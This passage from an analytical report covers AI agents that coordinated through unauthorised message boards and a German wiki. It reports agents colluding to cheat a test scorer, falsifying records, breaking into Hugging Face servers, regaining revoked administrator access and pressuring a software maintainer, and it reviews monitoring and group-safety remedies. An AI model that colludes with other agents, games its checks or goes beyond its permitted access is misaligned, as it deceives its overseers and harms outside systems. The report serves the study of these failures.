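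Telling a human was much rarer. A search of about 1,300 agent records found between three and six agents that considered it and none that tried. DeepMind's whistleblowers were more willing to complain, perhaps partly because they had an address to send complaints to. OpenAI's agents saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one, and some reported their concerns on the message board instead.

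### What a group can learn from a failed run

Wijk and colleagues list several results that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved, even in a very long run. The agents built altered versions of many test programs, learned part of how the scorer started up, and wrote tools to falsify records. They also maintained shared internet access and a system for tracking when their machines restarted.

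The best argument for this view is that some experiments cannot work for a lone agent. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never see what the scorer does next. On the board, an agent near the end of its budget could arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. The group could also learn from accidents. On 9 July an agent volunteered to test whether it could make its own machine restart, and did not come back. About ten minutes later, others had posted a warning not to repeat the test.

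The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers for such experiments. One agent agreed to a test that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to postpone it by two hours. It gave in after another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". This was strikingly cooperative, considering that o3 agents in the information-sharing game withheld facts they could have sent without any loss to themselves. It was also collusion, since the agents on the message board were helping one another cheat the people who had set the test.

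Many of the volunteers could have passed by submitting the flag, but they believed they had already failed because they had seen it without using the intended flaw. The group had persuaded them of this, so they gave up a passing score to study a check that did not exist.

The agents corrected some other mistakes. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others rejected the prediction soon after it failed. The agents could observe restarts but not their scores, so nothing on the board contradicted their belief about the scorer, and more discussion could not correct it.

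Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that the agents never found a general way to cheat the scorer, and that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped them and how much it distracted them. There was no comparison group of similar agents without a board. OpenAI is more confident that pooling work amplified the agents' abilities well beyond what one agent might achieve, but it also reports that all this activity did not improve their scores.

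### The limits of a six-day inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end of the second visit, they had about 285 agent records, which later turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 records, some of which the team already had. To check the larger set, the team took 100 random messages and found the likely author of 99. They estimate that the final set covers slightly more than 90% of activity on the board, so the broad sequence of events is fairly well established.

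The interpretation of those events is less certain. The records were far too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them, which makes the classifications of motives particularly uncertain. At least 7% of the records also contained falsified entries, although all the ones the inquiry found were small, obvious tests.

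OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the need to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

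### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI traces the board to the way it trains its models. They learn to divide a job among several agents that communicate through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training that lacked this tool found other ways to communicate. Often an agent came across a note that another had left for itself, and realised that other agents were present. Training then reinforced this kind of communication.

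In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. This fits OpenAI's explanation but does not show which part of the training caused the increase.

Agents were also more likely to discuss the impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, perhaps because they had more time to look for a way round their task.

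OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, an alert helps only if staff understand it, and they had already seen activity on the earlier board in late May and again on 27 June. OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. It is also training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stop when a task is broken.

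Deleting an agent's access does not remove what it has shared. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents benefited from work they had not done, much as the harmful agents in the misinformation simulations learned from their partners' experience.

### A German wiki and a British test

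Other OpenAI agents had already used a public website for the same purpose. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts from May to early July 2026, most of them on a little-used German wiki. The agents had to answer a series of questions by searching the web, and had as little as 65 seconds for some questions. They could read the internet but were not supposed to be able to write to it.

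Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that agents that met a question early sometimes posted the answer, and that others given the same question later used it. The agents also shared ways around their restrictions. Fourteen minutes after one such method was posted, another agent reported that it had worked. Sharing had a more obvious benefit here than in ExploitGym, because a ready answer helps an agent that has only a minute to search. The researchers could read only the posts, not the agents' reasoning or scores. They believe that these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

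OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, a day after the researchers published their findings, and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers soon added ten more websites to their report. On 10 September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that nobody had yet traced most of these to a company.

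The UK AI Security Institute saw contact between supposedly separate runs when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, agents coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that agents in other runs had created. In the same tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project and pressured its maintainer. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in OpenAI's case. Because it involved another company's model, factors specific to OpenAI probably don't fully explain this kind of coordination, but Anthropic may train its agents to work together in a similar way to OpenAI.

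### Did sharing make the agents more capable?

Anthropic's controlled search for security flaws in software gives a better measure of what a shared channel adds. Forty-five agents running on Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

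| Measure | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used (millions) | 27 | 6.5 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but they used about four times as many tokens. Roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

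The coordinating agents are still somewhat ahead in the last row, which uses Anthropic's rounded figures. Their rate may be too low, since they spent some of their tokens elsewhere. But they could choose the most promising places to search, while the independent agents had to stay in their assigned areas, so the test cannot separate the value of communication from the value of choosing where to look. That would require a silent baseline of 45 agents with the same freedom to search but no forum.

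Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common. But those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found, and the other nine would have added only about 3% to the coordinating agents' total.

The forum affected how the agents worked. They built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform independent searching in the future, but there is only weak evidence so far that it makes the search more efficient.

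A search for separate flaws may also understate how much sharing helps in an attack. If each flaw lies in one piece of code, an agent can find it without help. An attack often depends on a series of steps, so one agent's discovery can give others somewhere to start. Anderson adds that many agents can do more before defenders react. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several groups of machines. This suggests that sharing made them faster, but a single capable agent might have reached the same point with more time. The fraud simulations give clearer evidence that sharing helps, because researchers did remove a private channel in those.

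### Safe agents and unsafe groups

Developers usually test and monitor agents one at a time. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this is not enough, because a group can lack the safety properties of its members and have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. For example, each agent might accept correction from a human, but the group might keep working towards a goal after people have corrected some of its members.

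Anderson's clearest case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group divided its work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. A monitor that checked each agent's task separately could miss the campaign's purpose. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

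The attack on Hugging Face fits the argument less well. Many of the agents involved knew they were breaking the rules, so a monitor that read each agent's reasoning could have caught them. Anderson believes contact with the group made their behaviour worse, and cites agents that continued because others were already attacking.

Anderson also gives a rival explanation. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the roughly 1,200 agents on the board were a selected minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. They may have taken their peers' example as an excuse for something they were already inclined to do. Selection could also help explain why so few of them considered alerting a human, whereas DeepMind's objectors came from a whole population of agents.

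The concentration of unsolved tasks on the board supports this explanation. Selection alone cannot explain why participation jumped on 11 July, since most of the agents that joined in had already been on the board for hours. But the jump does not prove that the group changed the agents' values, because the successful method appeared at the same time and gave any agents that were already willing to cheat the means to do it.

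The agent that hesitated until it received a "GO" is better evidence of influence, though it is only one case. The tests of inherited work by Wu and colleagues also provide some evidence of influence, but they did not involve messages from other agents.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the agents were already cheating, developers can reduce the danger by removing impossible tasks and training each agent to stop when it is stuck. If contact with other agents changed their behaviour, developers also need to test how agents that start out behaving well act after they meet a group that behaves badly.

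An experiment in a simulated company could separate these effects by giving every agent the same impossible task and access to the same working method of attack. Some agents would find only a plain description of the method, while others would also see messages from peers who were using it. If the second group attacked more often, the difference would measure the peers' influence, because both groups would have the same reason and means to cheat.
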